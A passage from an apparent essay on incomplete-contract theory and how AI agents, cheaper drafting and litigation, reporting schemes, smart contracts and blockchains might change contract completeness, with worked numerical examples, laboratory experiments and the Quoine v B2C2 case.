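The procurement example in *Contractibility Design* behaves the same way. With Corrao and colleagues' illustrative values, the purchaser offers four effort levels. If front-end costs were a thousand times lower, their formula would give about 2,670 levels. That contract would still be coarse in the mathematical sense, but few purchasers would notice the difference from a complete one. The theorem that tiny costs leave gaps is therefore weaker evidence against Rinehart's hope than it first appears.

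A bigger limitation is that the model assumes the purchaser can prove any difference in effort at some finite cost. The supplier in the hold-up example cannot prove its adaptation to a court however much it spends, so a contract that specified more grades of adaptation would not help it. The model also requires outcomes to lie on a scale that the drafter knows in advance, which leaves out contingencies that nobody can describe.

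Rinehart also doubts that cheap drafting would make contracts complete. There may not be enough computing power to specify every contingency, and data logs, model weights and a model's own explanations may not meet legal standards of proof. Many AI systems are also probabilistic, which blurs the line between a deliberate breach and an accident. The doubt about proof matters most where proof is impossible, because in the model, proof that is merely expensive does not make a contract coarse.

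Finally, Rinehart suspects that a court would throw out a contract that two AI agents had negotiated. Every US state prohibits people who are not lawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and courts have ruled against the online service LegalZoom for answering specific questions about contract terms. Companies already let software settle routine purchases, so they evidently don't expect courts to throw out those contracts.

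### When disputes get cheaper too

AI also helps lawyers prepare lawsuits. Thompson calls this the litigation effect and points out that it gives parties less reason to write longer contracts. The van buyer pays for clauses to avoid a costly dispute, so if disputes become cheaper, the clauses are worth less to him.

In the illustration, cheaper disputes would reduce *V*, the cost of a poor fit. All three formulas depend only on the ratio of *V* to the drafting cost. If AI made both ten times smaller, the number of categories would not change.

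Thompson assumes that the two effects are about equally strong and predicts different results in different markets. Contracts for large construction projects should become more complete, because almost any delay or error is expensive. In commodity trading and mass consumer goods, Thompson expects people to write less into their contracts and go to court more.

Cheap help after a dispute could replace some drafting. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) proposes that judges use a language model to determine what a contract should require in situations its terms don't cover. Each side could look for a model that favors it, so the parties would name the model in the original contract, in what the paper calls a choice-of-model clause. If they trusted the model's answers, that clause could replace many others.

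Someone also has to read each new clause. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, gives the example of a lumber seller who offers delivery for an extra $50. The buyer would gain if hiring a driver costs $80 and lose if it costs $30, and finding out which takes effort. If buyers accepted such offers without checking, sellers would slip in clauses that benefit only themselves. Buyers may therefore reject a complicated clause outright, even when it would help both sides, and sellers who expect this won't propose it.

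AI agents make contracts easier to read as well as write, so this cause of gaps should weaken. But the buyer's agent must also estimate what the clause is worth to this buyer, which requires information that the wording doesn't contain, such as the price of a driver.

### Clauses left out on purpose

Drafting costs don't easily explain some of the most familiar gaps in contracts. Few contracts in 2020 said what should happen in a pandemic. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024), in *More is Less*, observe that people could surely describe a pandemic in terms a court can check, and that after 2020 nobody could call one unimaginable. Yet they know of no evidence of a rush to add pandemic clauses. Many contracts also don't specify a penalty for breach, although breach is neither rare nor hard to describe. If the parties leave such terms out for reasons other than drafting costs, they will still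 leave them out when drafting is free.

#### Keeping quiet about one's own situation

Asking for a clause can reveal information to the other side. Rasmusen describes a professional athlete who asks for extra health insurance, which leads the team to suspect an injury, and an industrial buyer who asks for a guaranteed minimum quantity, which leads the seller to conclude that the buyer has no other source. The team may then offer a lower salary, and the seller may raise the price, so the athlete and the buyer might have done better not to ask.

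Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, proved that private information of this kind makes contracts less complete than they would be if both sides knew everything. The result also requires drafting or enforcement to cost something because, as Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart explain, private information usually distorts a term without removing it. For example, insurers sell low-risk customers partial cover to separate them from high-risk ones. The athlete would likewise ask for a little insurance, because that is weaker evidence of an injury than asking for full cover. The clause disappears entirely only when even a small one costs something to write or enforce. If AI agents made both drafting and enforcement free, this theory would predict fewer missing clauses and more weak ones.

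The motive belongs to the principal, who has a secret about their health or suppliers. Software faces the same problem when it bargains for such a principal. An agent could try to hide the signal by requesting the same long list of protections for every athlete. This works until a healthy athlete's agent offers to give up the insurance in return for higher pay. The athletes who keep the insurance then look less healthy again.

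#### Leaving room to punish

Some contracts leave out terms that a court could easily enforce, because other terms cannot be enforced. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that this is often the best design. Suppose a buyer cannot prove that a seller's goods are of poor quality. If the contract fixes the price and the quantity, the seller can deliver poor goods and still sell the full amount. If it fixes only the price, the buyer can respond to poor goods by ordering fewer, which gives the seller a reason to deliver good ones.

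Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, tested this idea on people. Buyers in a laboratory market offered contracts to sellers and chose how much of the deal a computer would enforce. When the computer could enforce any level of quality, 81 percent of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half reached the most efficient quality. In other sessions, it could enforce only rough differences in quality, much as a court might recognize a defective product but not a slightly inferior one. When buyers and sellers in these sessions had an 80 percent chance of trading with each other again after each round, about 65 percent of trades used incomplete contracts. Many buyers left out quality levels that the computer would have enforced for free and relied instead on promises of a bonus for better work.

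Such promises depend on the prospect of future trade. When the chance of another trade was only 50 percent, the parties went back to complete contracts for most trades. Sellers tended to reject promised bonuses that looked too good to be true, and they were right on average, because buyers often failed to pay.

This motive does not depend on human feelings. An AI agent that remembers past orders can reduce the next one after a bad delivery, perhaps more reliably than a busy purchasing manager would. Leaving room to punish is useful only if the two principals expect to trade enough in the future. If agents make finding new partners so easy that principals switch with every order, the threat of smaller future orders will have little effect, and contracts should become more complete for a reason unrelated to drafting costs.

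A drafter can also use vagueness to exploit the other party's caution. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gain from deliberate ambiguity can have no fixed limit when the other party judges each action by its worst possible result. An AI agent that weighed outcomes by their likelihood would not respond this way unless its principal had told it to be equally cautious, so a change of software could remove the drafter's motive.

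#### Clauses that start new arguments

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that a clause can do harm even when it costs nothing to write and reveals nothing to the other party. People use the terms of a contract to judge what they deserve, so a clause that settles one case also gives the parties a new basis for argument in the cases it doesn't cover.

In the model, a buyer always wants a basic product and sometimes needs an add-on. The parties could leave the add-on out of the contract and agree on a price when the need arises, or they could write a clause that sets its price for an event that a court can verify. That event covers several situations that a court cannot tell apart.

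One version of their numerical example shows the problem. The event covers two situations. In one, the add-on is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6; in the other, it is worth 14 and costs 10. The clause sets a price of 10 for both. Then something happens that the clause does not cover, and the add-on is now worth 50 and costs 40. Assume both parties consider an equal split of any gain fair.

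Without the clause, they would split the gain of 10 equally and agree on a price of 45. With the clause, the seller can point to the first situation, in which it would have earned 4. It feels entitled to that 4 plus half of the additional gain of 6, so it expects a price of 47. The buyer points to the second situation, in which the seller would have earned nothing, and by the same reasoning expects 43. If they compromise on 45, each feels cheated by 2. In the model, people who feel cheated keep to the letter of the contract but perform worse in ways that nobody can prove. If each unit of grievance causes half a unit of damage, the clause wastes 2 of the gain of 10.

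The clause does spare the parties an argument when the event itself occurs. Which effect is larger depends on how self-serving their views of fairness are. If each side always feels entitled to nearly the whole gain, they will quarrel bitterly with or without the clause, so it makes sense to settle as much as possible in advance. Parties with similar ideas of fairness do better to write less. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart therefore expect contracts to become less complete as partners get to know each other. They also suggest this is why acquisition agreements let a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" without listing what counts as one.

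Cheaper drafting does not solve this problem, because the event is broad for a reason that better wording cannot change: a court cannot tell the two situations apart. If it could, the parties could replace the broad event with a separate clause for each situation. In the example, each clause could split its own gain equally, and the parties would again agree on 45.

Of the three motives, this one depends most on human psychology. Software would not necessarily feel cheated, so an extra clause might do no harm if AI agents both negotiated the deal and carried it out. The simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* is based on the expectation that agents can make a contract less likely to break down by adding contingencies, contrary to *More is Less*. But language models learn from human writing and might imitate human ideas of what a contract entitles each party to.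 Experiments on hold-up have begun to test this. In most trade, people also still do the work after the agents have agreed, and the supplier's staff can do a worse job if they think the buyer's agent took advantage of them.

### Two predictions about consumer contracts

Consumers rarely negotiate the contracts they sign, so AI affects these contracts mainly after they are signed. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the legal scholar Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395, days after she complained about two years of broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter that cited the city's rent rules and called the increase retaliation. The landlord fixed the machines. Hoffman asks how firms will write their contracts once many customers can use AI this way.

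Firms may write more detailed contracts. If customers can dispute every ambiguity at no cost, firms have reason to define each term and tighten each exclusion, and they can use AI to look for weak points before a customer does.

Firms may instead write vaguer terms. Hoffman thinks AI is best at attacking explicit rules, because a language model given a clear exclusion and a sympathetic story will produce three reasons why the exclusion does not apply. A standard such as "reasonable wear and tear" is harder to attack, since the argument depends on facts that the firm often has and the customer does not. A reader of Hoffman's essay adds that each new term gives the customer's AI something else to dispute.

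Hoffman guesses that firms will make the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and the procedure for making one stricter, with short deadlines, more required documents and duties to cooperate with an investigation. Vaguer grounds would fit Thompson's prediction that mass consumer contracts will become less complete. Stricter procedures would work only if they can defeat an AI assistant. Phone-only cancellation mostly did so in Huang and Xiao's car rental tests, though few of their simulated sellers chose to obstruct customers. Hoffman gives examples of firms changing their terms but no measurements.

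Firms are also using AI to answer customers. The insurer Allstate sends about 50,000 messages a day about claims, and AI now drafts nearly all of them for its staff to check. A good letter used to show that a customer had paid a lawyer and would probably persist. Now that anyone can produce one, Hoffman expects firms to look for signs of persistence that are harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator or an appearance in small claims court. The outcome of a dispute would then depend less on the contract's wording than on whether the regulator has time to read the complaint.

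## Bounded rationality and contingencies nobody foresaw

Easier drafting helps only with clauses that somebody can think of and knows how to finish. *Complexity and Contract* notes that Williamson, building on Herbert Simon's work, considered the impossibility of planning for every contingency a fundamental reason for transaction costs. Bounded rationality covers three limits that AI affects in different ways. The parties may lack the time or computing power to work through all the cases they know about. They may never think of some event. Or they may be able to name an event but not know how to respond, because the best response depends on facts that will emerge later.

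### A billion cases

Suppose 30 things might or might not happen during a contract, such as a strike, a new tariff or a broken machine. They can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. No lawyer could write a clause for each, but most of the combinations are very unlikely. If each event independently has a 2 percent chance of happening, there is a 97.8 percent chance that at most two will happen, and only 466 combinations include two or fewer events. An AI agent could draft 466 clauses at little cost. A single formula, such as a price that follows the supplier's fuel costs, can also cover many combinations.

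People usually shorten the list by using categories. If the parties sort the 30 events into five categories of six, such as natural disasters and changes of law, and ask only whether anything in each category has happened, they have 32 cases. But a category combines events that call for different responses, such as a flood that delays a delivery by a day and an earthquake that destroys the factory. The one case in which something has happened in every category contains about 992 million of the original combinations. Drafters often respond by requiring a "reasonable" adjustment or negotiations in good faith, which postpones the decision.

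The best AI models of late 2026 can solve very hard problems that are well specified, so limited computing power is a weak reason to expect gaps in ordinary contracts. Theorists have also described cases where more computing power wouldn't help. *Unforeseen Contingencies* models two parties who want to share a risk but can only write clauses that mention a finite number of features of the world. The best way to share the risk may depend on the world's features in such a complex way that no clause approximates it, even though both parties can calculate what they expect to earn. This proves that such cases can exist, but not that they are common.

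Thinking ahead also takes effort, and people can do too much of it. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart describe a model by Jean Tirole in which the parties know that they may have overlooked a better design for the product. Each can put effort into searching for one, partly to avoid a weak position in later renegotiation, and contracts may become too complete as a result. AI agents would make each search easier, but two agents that search mainly to protect themselves from each other could still waste effort. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also describe a model by Patrick Bolton and Antoine Faure-Grimaud in which the parties may put off thinking about unlikely events and instead agree on who will decide, particularly if their interests are similar.

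### Covered events without an agreed response

An AI agent that has read far more than any lawyer should overlook fewer events when drafting a contract. It will still miss some, because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made. An agent often couldn't describe a future invention well enough to price its effects without first inventing it.

A clause about "any event beyond the parties' control" can cover events that nobody has conceived of, but the parties still have no agreed response to them. The owner of the power plant in Hart's example has a similar difficulty. The owner knows from the start that the coal should be pure, but coal can contain many impurities, and the owner can't say in advance which one will matter.

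A change in the law can raise the same problem. Suppose a data center operator has promised a foreign AI lab five years of computing and installed special equipment for it. A new rule then requires a license to supply such labs with computing power from advanced chips. A standard change-of-law clause would probably cover the rule and excuse the operator from supplying the lab while the operator has no license. But the clause may not specify who pays for the equipment, or whether the lab must keep paying while the operator applies for a license.

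The two could have agreed in advance to share any such loss equally. That would settle the question, but sometimes badly, because the operator might find another customer within a month, or the equipment might be useless to anyone else. Scott observes that parties often prefer a simple contract and expect to renegotiate once they know more, relying on reputation and future business to keep each other honest.

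### Describing events afterwards

Models of incomplete contracts usually assumed that people could not describe future events but could calculate how their investments would pay off. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that these assumptions are hard to reconcile. They proved that people who can forecast their possible payoffs and the probability of each can often do as well as if they could describe every event in advance.

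The argument starts from the fact that events matter to the parties only through their payoffs. A buyer and a seller may not know which product they will need in five years but still know that one version will be valuable and the others worthless. They can write a contract that refers to the possible products by number and sets a price for each possible combination of values. Once the facts are known, one party reports which product each number stands for and what each product is worth to each side. The other party can challenge the report, and the contract sets fines that make lying unprofitable.

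In the simplest version, which needs no fines, the seller describes a product once the need is clear. The buyer either accepts it and pays a price fixed in advance, equal to the value of the right product, or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller can earn money only by describing the right product. A payment at signing can divide the gains however the parties like.

Even in more complicated cases, the parties would rarely need the full procedure. One can propose a single action and the other can accept it, since both know how a challenge would end.

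The theorem assumes that both parties learn the facts, that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible, and that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. It also fails for some kinds of evidence. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if the worker makes an effort and red otherwise. Parties who foresee this can agree to pay only for blue widgets. If they don't foresee it, they can't rely on a later report about color, because color doesn't affect what either side wants, so their choices can't expose a lie. An AI agent that knew in advance which signs would reveal careless work could therefore write a better contract.

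### A scheme for the adapted unit

The supplier in the hold-up example can spend 8 to raise the value of a unit to one buyer from 10 to 22, and no court can verify that it has done so. A scheme of this type could work as follows:

1. The buyer announces "adapted" or "plain". If it announces "adapted", it pays 15 and the procedure ends.
2. If it announces "plain", the supplier can accept a price of 5 or challenge the announcement.
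3. After a challenge, the buyer owes a fine of 10 and can either buy the unit for 12 or refuse it. If it buys, the fine goes to the supplier. If it refuses, nobody gets the unit, the supplier also owes a fine of 10, and both fines go to a third party. All fines are due at the end.

| After the supplier has adapted the unit | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain, net of its cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer tells the truth | 22 − 15 = 7 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
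| Buyer lies, supplier accepts | 22 − 5 = 17 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Buyer lies, supplier challenges, buyer buys | 22 − 12 − 10 = 0 | 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 |
| Buyer lies, supplier challenges, buyer refuses | −10 | −10 − 8 = −18 |

The choice at the end reveals whether the buyer lied. A buyer with an adapted unit is willing to pay 12 for it, because it is worth 22. A buyer with a plain unit would refuse to pay 12 for something worth 10. The supplier therefore gains from a challenge if the buyer lied, and loses from it otherwise. A buyer who expects this tells the truth and gets 7 instead of 0. The supplier earns 7 if it adapts the unit and 5 if it doesn't, so it adapts. The court only has to know what the parties announced and collect the money, without ever examining the unit.

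### Renegotiation and too many possible products

The scheme works only if the parties follow it to the end. Suppose the buyer lies, the supplier challenges, and the buyer threatens to refuse the unit. Each would then lose 10, and a unit worth 22 would go to waste. Both would do better to cancel the contract and its fines, then trade. If they split the gain equally, each ends up with 11, before counting the supplier's cost. The buyer then earns 11 by lying and only 7 by telling the truth. The supplier is left with 11 − 8 = 3, the same as it would earn from adapting without a contract, so it doesn't adapt.

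Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could prevent this by agreeing that if they ever sign a second contract, whoever reveals it can collect a large penalty from the other. Each would then have a reason to reveal any new deal, so neither would sign one. Alternatively, a party who makes a false challenge could pay the other a fine of random size. Such a fine can be a heavy burden for a payer who dislikes risk, even if it is worth nothing to the recipient. The random fine would work less well between large companies whose agents make thousands of small deals, since such companies have little reason to fear the risk in any one deal.

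In *Complexity and Renegotiation*, Segal (1999) assumes that the parties cannot prevent renegotiation. In the model, *n* trades are possible and only one will turn out to be efficient. As *n* grows, the outcome under the best contract approaches the outcome with no contract, even if the contract can depend on reports the parties make later. Hart and Moore (1999) reach a similar result in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, which they wrote partly in reply to Maskin and Tirole.

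A simpler calculation shows how complexity can have this effect. Suppose a court can recognize an adaptation if the contract describes it exactly, but the parties must pick one of *n* equally likely versions to describe when they sign. If they pick correctly, the supplier receives the full 12 that adaptation adds. Otherwise they renegotiate and it receives 6. Its expected return is 6 + 6/*n*, which covers its cost of 8 only if there are at most three versions. If 30 yes-or-no features define the product, there are about 1.07 billion versions, and the contract adds almost nothing to the 6 the supplier would receive through renegotiation.

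Hart explains that these results need three assumptions: both parties are indifferent to risk, they cannot involve a third party, and they can always renegotiate after the agreed procedure ends. He admits he isn't very comfortable with them. Other economists questioned how the models treat bargaining. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, object that Hart and Moore assume one party can extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. They show that without this assumption, a simple contract giving the buyer an option to purchase leads to the efficient result however complex the setting. Evans (2002), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, lets the parties bargain without a deadline. One party sets the terms, and the other has an option to trade on them that never expires. Efficient investment is then generally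 possible.

Whether complexity makes contracts fail therefore depends on how the parties bargain afterwards. If AI agents refused to make threats that would hurt their own principals, Lyon and Rasmusen's result would be more relevant.

Hart also discusses a contract that describes no events or products. It lets one side make a final offer and heavily penalizes any counteroffer. If the supplier had this right, it could charge 22 for the adapted unit, so it would adapt. A platform that controlled the messages between two agents could easily enforce such a rule. AI sellers would probably use the right to take nearly all of the gain, as those in Erdogan and colleagues' price game did when they knew the buyer's value and made the only offer. But a buyer who expected to lose the entire gain would have no reason to invest, and the principals could still negotiate outside the platform.

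Hart knows of few real contracts that assign bargaining power in this way, and of none that use a Maskin-Tirole scheme. He is not convinced that the courts are to blame, because many smart judges would eventually have learned to enforce such schemes. He concludes that the parties are not fully rational. If he is right, software that reasons better than people might be the first to use these schemes.

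### How people play these schemes

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a similar scheme on 348 students in Melbourne. In each round, a buyer received a good worth either 70 or 20, and both buyer and seller knew which. The buyer announced a value and paid half of it unless the seller challenged the announcement. If the seller did, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and then received an offer that only a buyer who had understated the value should accept.

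The later stages worked nearly as intended. Sellers challenged 93.4 percent of lies and only 4.1 percent of truthful reports of a high value, and buyers caught lying accepted the offer more than 90 percent of the time. But buyers still lied about 30.8 percent of high-value goods, and the rate was above 20 percent even in the tenth round.

Many buyers were afraid to be honest. Unlike in the scheme for the adapted unit, the seller could also challenge a high announcement, and a challenge cost an honest buyer at least 25. A buyer who lied would still earn at least 20 if challenged. In a follow-up with 90 people, buyers on average put the chance of a challenge at 30.4 percent after telling the truth and 58.7 percent after lying. The actual rates were 9.1 and 85 percent. Given the average beliefs, a buyer would expect to earn about 17 from telling the truth and 37 from lying. At the actual rates,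 telling the truth earned about 30 and lying 26. Even most of the honest reports came from buyers who expected to earn more by lying, so Aghion and colleagues attribute much of the honesty to a dislike of lying. Buyers who lied every time never learned how rarely sellers challenged honest announcements.

Aghion and colleagues then tried a simpler scheme in which sellers could not challenge a high announcement. The change greatly reduced lying when both sides knew the value for certain.

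Small errors in what people knew did more lasting damage. When each side's information was wrong 5 percent of the time, buyers lied about 45.9 percent of the goods that seemed to have a high value, and this rose to 52.2 percent with 10 percent errors. Even a 1 percent error rate raised lying to about the same level as a 5 percent rate. Lying also remained common under the simpler scheme.

Fines can also make people angry. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that people retaliated against legitimate challenges. A new scheme designed to account for this retaliation achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

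### Would AI agents play them better?

AI agents could avoid some of these mistakes. A buyer's agent could play thousands of practice rounds against common models and learn how often they challenge truthful reports. In the Melbourne game, if sellers challenge every lie, a buyer earns more by telling the truth as long as sellers challenge fewer than 25 percent of truthful reports. If sellers fail to challenge 15 percent of lies, as in the follow-up, that limit falls to 15 percent. An agent also has no need to take revenge, although its principal may want to.

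An agent may not know which model it faces or what instructions that model has. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations sometimes accepted losing contracts, so an agent can reasonably worry that the other side will act irrationally.

Errors in information are harder to overcome, because they undermine the scheme even when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose a buyer has information that the good is worth 20 and reports this honestly, but the seller challenges the report. If the buyer believes that the seller challenges only reports it considers false, the buyer will conclude that one of them has wrong information. To the buyer, the good is now equally likely to be worth 20 or 70, which averages 45, so the buyer should accept the offer to buy it for 25. A seller who can predict this has a reason to challenge honest reports too, so buyers can no longer infer anything from a challenge.

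AI agents would face the same problem if they judged an adapted unit from test results that were occasionally wrong. They could reduce the errors by sharing their data, but the 1 percent test suggests that nearly perfect agreement may not be enough. Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden (2009), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem*, had already asked how robust such schemes are. The schemes are therefore most likely to work for AI agents where both sides read the same reliable record. If a court can read that record too, the parties can write an ordinary clause instead.

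### With unlimited computing power

Even unlimited computing power would not give an agent facts that the other side keeps secret. A buyer's agent might infer a supplier's costs from its offers, but the supplier's agent can work out what its offers reveal and change them. Maskin and Tirole's proof assumes that both sides learn the facts, although they conjecture that the result also holds when one side knows more.

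The behavior of other agents would also remain hard to predict. Each agent's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and sometimes the best strategy is to be unpredictable. For example, when the information in the Melbourne game contains errors, in one possible equilibrium sellers challenge some honest reports at random. A more powerful computer can calculate the probability of a challenge, but it can't predict whether the seller will challenge the next report.

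A contract can also create new events by giving the other side a reason to look for loopholes. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) models a buyer who wants an improved version of a product but can't be sure of describing it accurately. With some probability, the seller can make an effort to produce something different that still meets the description. The buyer's AI agent could search a draft for such loopholes before the buyer signs, but the seller's agent could keep looking for ones it missed throughout the life of the contract.

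AI may speed up technical change and so increase the number of surprises during a contract. Suppose that unforeseen inventions disrupt a certain type of contract at random, once every ten years on average. A five-year contract then has a 61 percent chance of running its full term without a disruption. If the inventions arrive four times as often, the chance falls to 14 percent, and the parties would have to shorten the contract to 15 months to restore it to 61 percent. A supplier whose specialized equipment takes five years to pay for itself would then have to renegotiate three times before recovering its cost.

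## What courts, programs and AI judges can verify and enforce

Even when the parties foresee an event and agree on a response, their clause works only if the enforcer can establish what happened. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) illustrates this with a dispute that US courts decided in 1901 and 1902. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents a salmon, and shipped them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, they refused to fish unless the company raised the $50 to $100.

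The fishermen's demand for higher pay may have been fair. The association had bought a new kind of net that could last several seasons, and the fishermen, trained never to reuse a net, may have honestly expected a poor catch. The demand may also have been hold-up, since the association had already paid to bring them north, and they had just met other fishermen who earned twice as much. The trial court upheld the higher pay and the appeals court rejected it. Later research found that neither court had fully understood the facts. Even with a longer contract, the judges would not have known what the fishermen believed about the nets.

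An enforcer can be useful without always being right. Suppose the supplier and the buyer agree on one price for an adapted unit and a lower one for a plain unit, and an enforcer decides at no cost which price applies. The enforcer is right with probability *q*, whether or not the unit is adapted. If the prices differ by *G*, adapting raises the supplier's expected price by *G*(2*q* − 1). Adapting costs the supplier 8, so the increase must be at least 8 to cover it. If the prices differ by 10, the enforcer must be right at least 90 percent of the time.

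A larger difference would make up for a less accurate enforcer, but Holden and Malani note that courts often refuse to enforce agreed damages above the actual loss. A buyer who receives a plain unit instead of an adapted one loses 12, which would cap *G* at 12. The enforcer must then be right at least five times in six. If the enforcer only guesses, the supplier has no reason to adapt, however large the difference.

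### What agents can record

AI agents negotiate in text, so they can keep a full record of who offered what, when, and with what information. Sensors can record physical facts, such as the temperature of a vaccine shipment throughout its journey. If adapting the unit means machining a part to a certain thickness, a measuring device can confirm the thickness, and an ordinary clause with a price of 15 solves the supplier's problem.

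Records are less useful for verifying quality, effort and good faith. A log can show that an engineering firm's agents ran 200 simulations of a bridge, but a judge must still decide whether a careful firm would have run more, or different ones. If the firm were paid per simulation, it would run more simulations whether or not they were useful.

Courts may also find it hard to interpret the logs. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* lists as unsolved the problem of proving what happened when the witness is a black-box AI system. A log of an agent's messages is fairly solid evidence, but the agent's explanation of why it sent them is weaker, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

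The value of a record also depends on who keeps it. Suppose adapting a unit costs the supplier 8, the buyer pays 12 more if the unit passes a test, and the supplier runs the test. If the supplier can fake a pass for less than 8, it will find faking cheaper than adapting, and a buyer who expects this will not agree to pay the extra 12. A test that can be faked still works if faking a pass costs more than adapting the unit. If the buyer runs the test, it can withhold a good result. An outsider, such as a laboratory or the platform on which the parties' agents met, can run the test instead, but then both parties depend on its honesty and its willingness to release the data.

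### Code that pays

Software can enforce some terms as well as record facts. A smart contract is a program that carries out a transaction automatically when certain conditions hold. For example, it could replace an escrow agent by holding the buyer's 15 in an account that only the program controls. If the carrier's tracking system reports delivery by June 1, the program pays the supplier. Otherwise it returns the money on June 2. For a digital product, the program can also hold the access key and release it at the moment of payment.

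The tracking system is an oracle, the programmers' term for an outside source that supplies a program with facts. The program cannot check those facts, so it would pay even if the delivered crate were empty. Whoever runs the oracle can therefore decide the outcome. In addition, no carrier knows whether the supplier has adapted the unit.

A program also follows its instructions when events make them absurd. In the earlier example of the peas, a court would probably excuse the seller after the hurricane, but a program that fines late deliveries would collect the fine unless its author had included an exception for hurricanes.

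### Blockchains and hold-up

If one party ran the program, that party could stop it or change the record. A blockchain prevents this by keeping the record on many computers, so altering it would take an enormous amount of computing power. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* treats the blockchain network as a new kind of enforcer, alongside a manager inside a firm, a court and the social network that punishes a bad reputation.

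Holden and Malani argue that such programs could help solve hold-up by committing the parties to the penalties that reporting schemes and similar contracts need. A program on a blockchain could collect the penalties without a court, even if a party later wanted to cancel them.

To run the reporting scheme for the adapted unit, the program would need to record only the parties' announcements and the handover of the unit, so it would not need an oracle to judge the unit's quality. But it could collect only money that it already held. The buyer might owe up to 22, a price of 12 plus a fine of 10, and the supplier might owe a fine of 10. Both would have to deposit these sums before the supplier started work, tying up 32 for a unit worth 22. If the work took a year and the money could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the deposits would cost 3.2, which is most of the net gain of 4 from adapting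 the unit.

Small errors in what each side knows kept buyers lying in the Melbourne experiment. Holden and Malani accept that their proposal doesn't overcome this problem, though they suggest that an open ledger might make it less severe. A program alone also can't stop the parties from making a new deal elsewhere. Governments could ban such programs, but Holden and Malani expect courts to intervene mainly when one party has much more bargaining power. Malani advised a blockchain company, and both had consulted for a startup in the field, but they state that neither role bears on the question.

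Open ledgers also have drawbacks. The economists Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He have warned that sharing transaction information widely can help sellers collude. Traders on a blockchain can also use pseudonyms, and *Smart contracts and transaction costs* observes that this makes it harder to punish them by damaging their reputations.

### A price of ten bitcoin

The Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose after programs traded in conditions their programmers had not expected. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its order program, which lost access to outside prices. The number of orders on the exchange then fell.

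The trading firm B2C2 used software that set its prices from other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it could keep running if it found too few orders. The exchange's own software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best available price. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate, and the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades.

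Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. It could do so immediately because it kept the ledger, whereas B2C2 had to sue and did not get the appeal ruling until February 2020. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that mentioned cancelling trades at abnormal prices, but the judges found nothing in the contract that allowed the reversal.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this defense depends partly on what the other side knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until they were over. The majority therefore considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. Boonen had thought such a trade unlikely and had chosen the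 price mainly to protect his firm, so the trades were valid. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

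The majority's approach suits software that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. A language-model agent could encounter an offer at 250 times the market rate, infer that the other side has made a mistake, and accept at once, although neither its developer nor its principal had considered that case. Its log might contain the inference. A court would then have to decide whether the agent's inference counts as its principal's knowledge. Mance's test avoids this question because it depends on what a reasonable person would have seen.

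### Contracts that no human has read

US law accepted contracts between programs long before language models existed. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Under the Massachusetts version, in the General Court's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases under the act. This weakens Rinehart's prediction that courts would throw out a contract negotiated by two agents, although he based it on separate rules about who may practice law.

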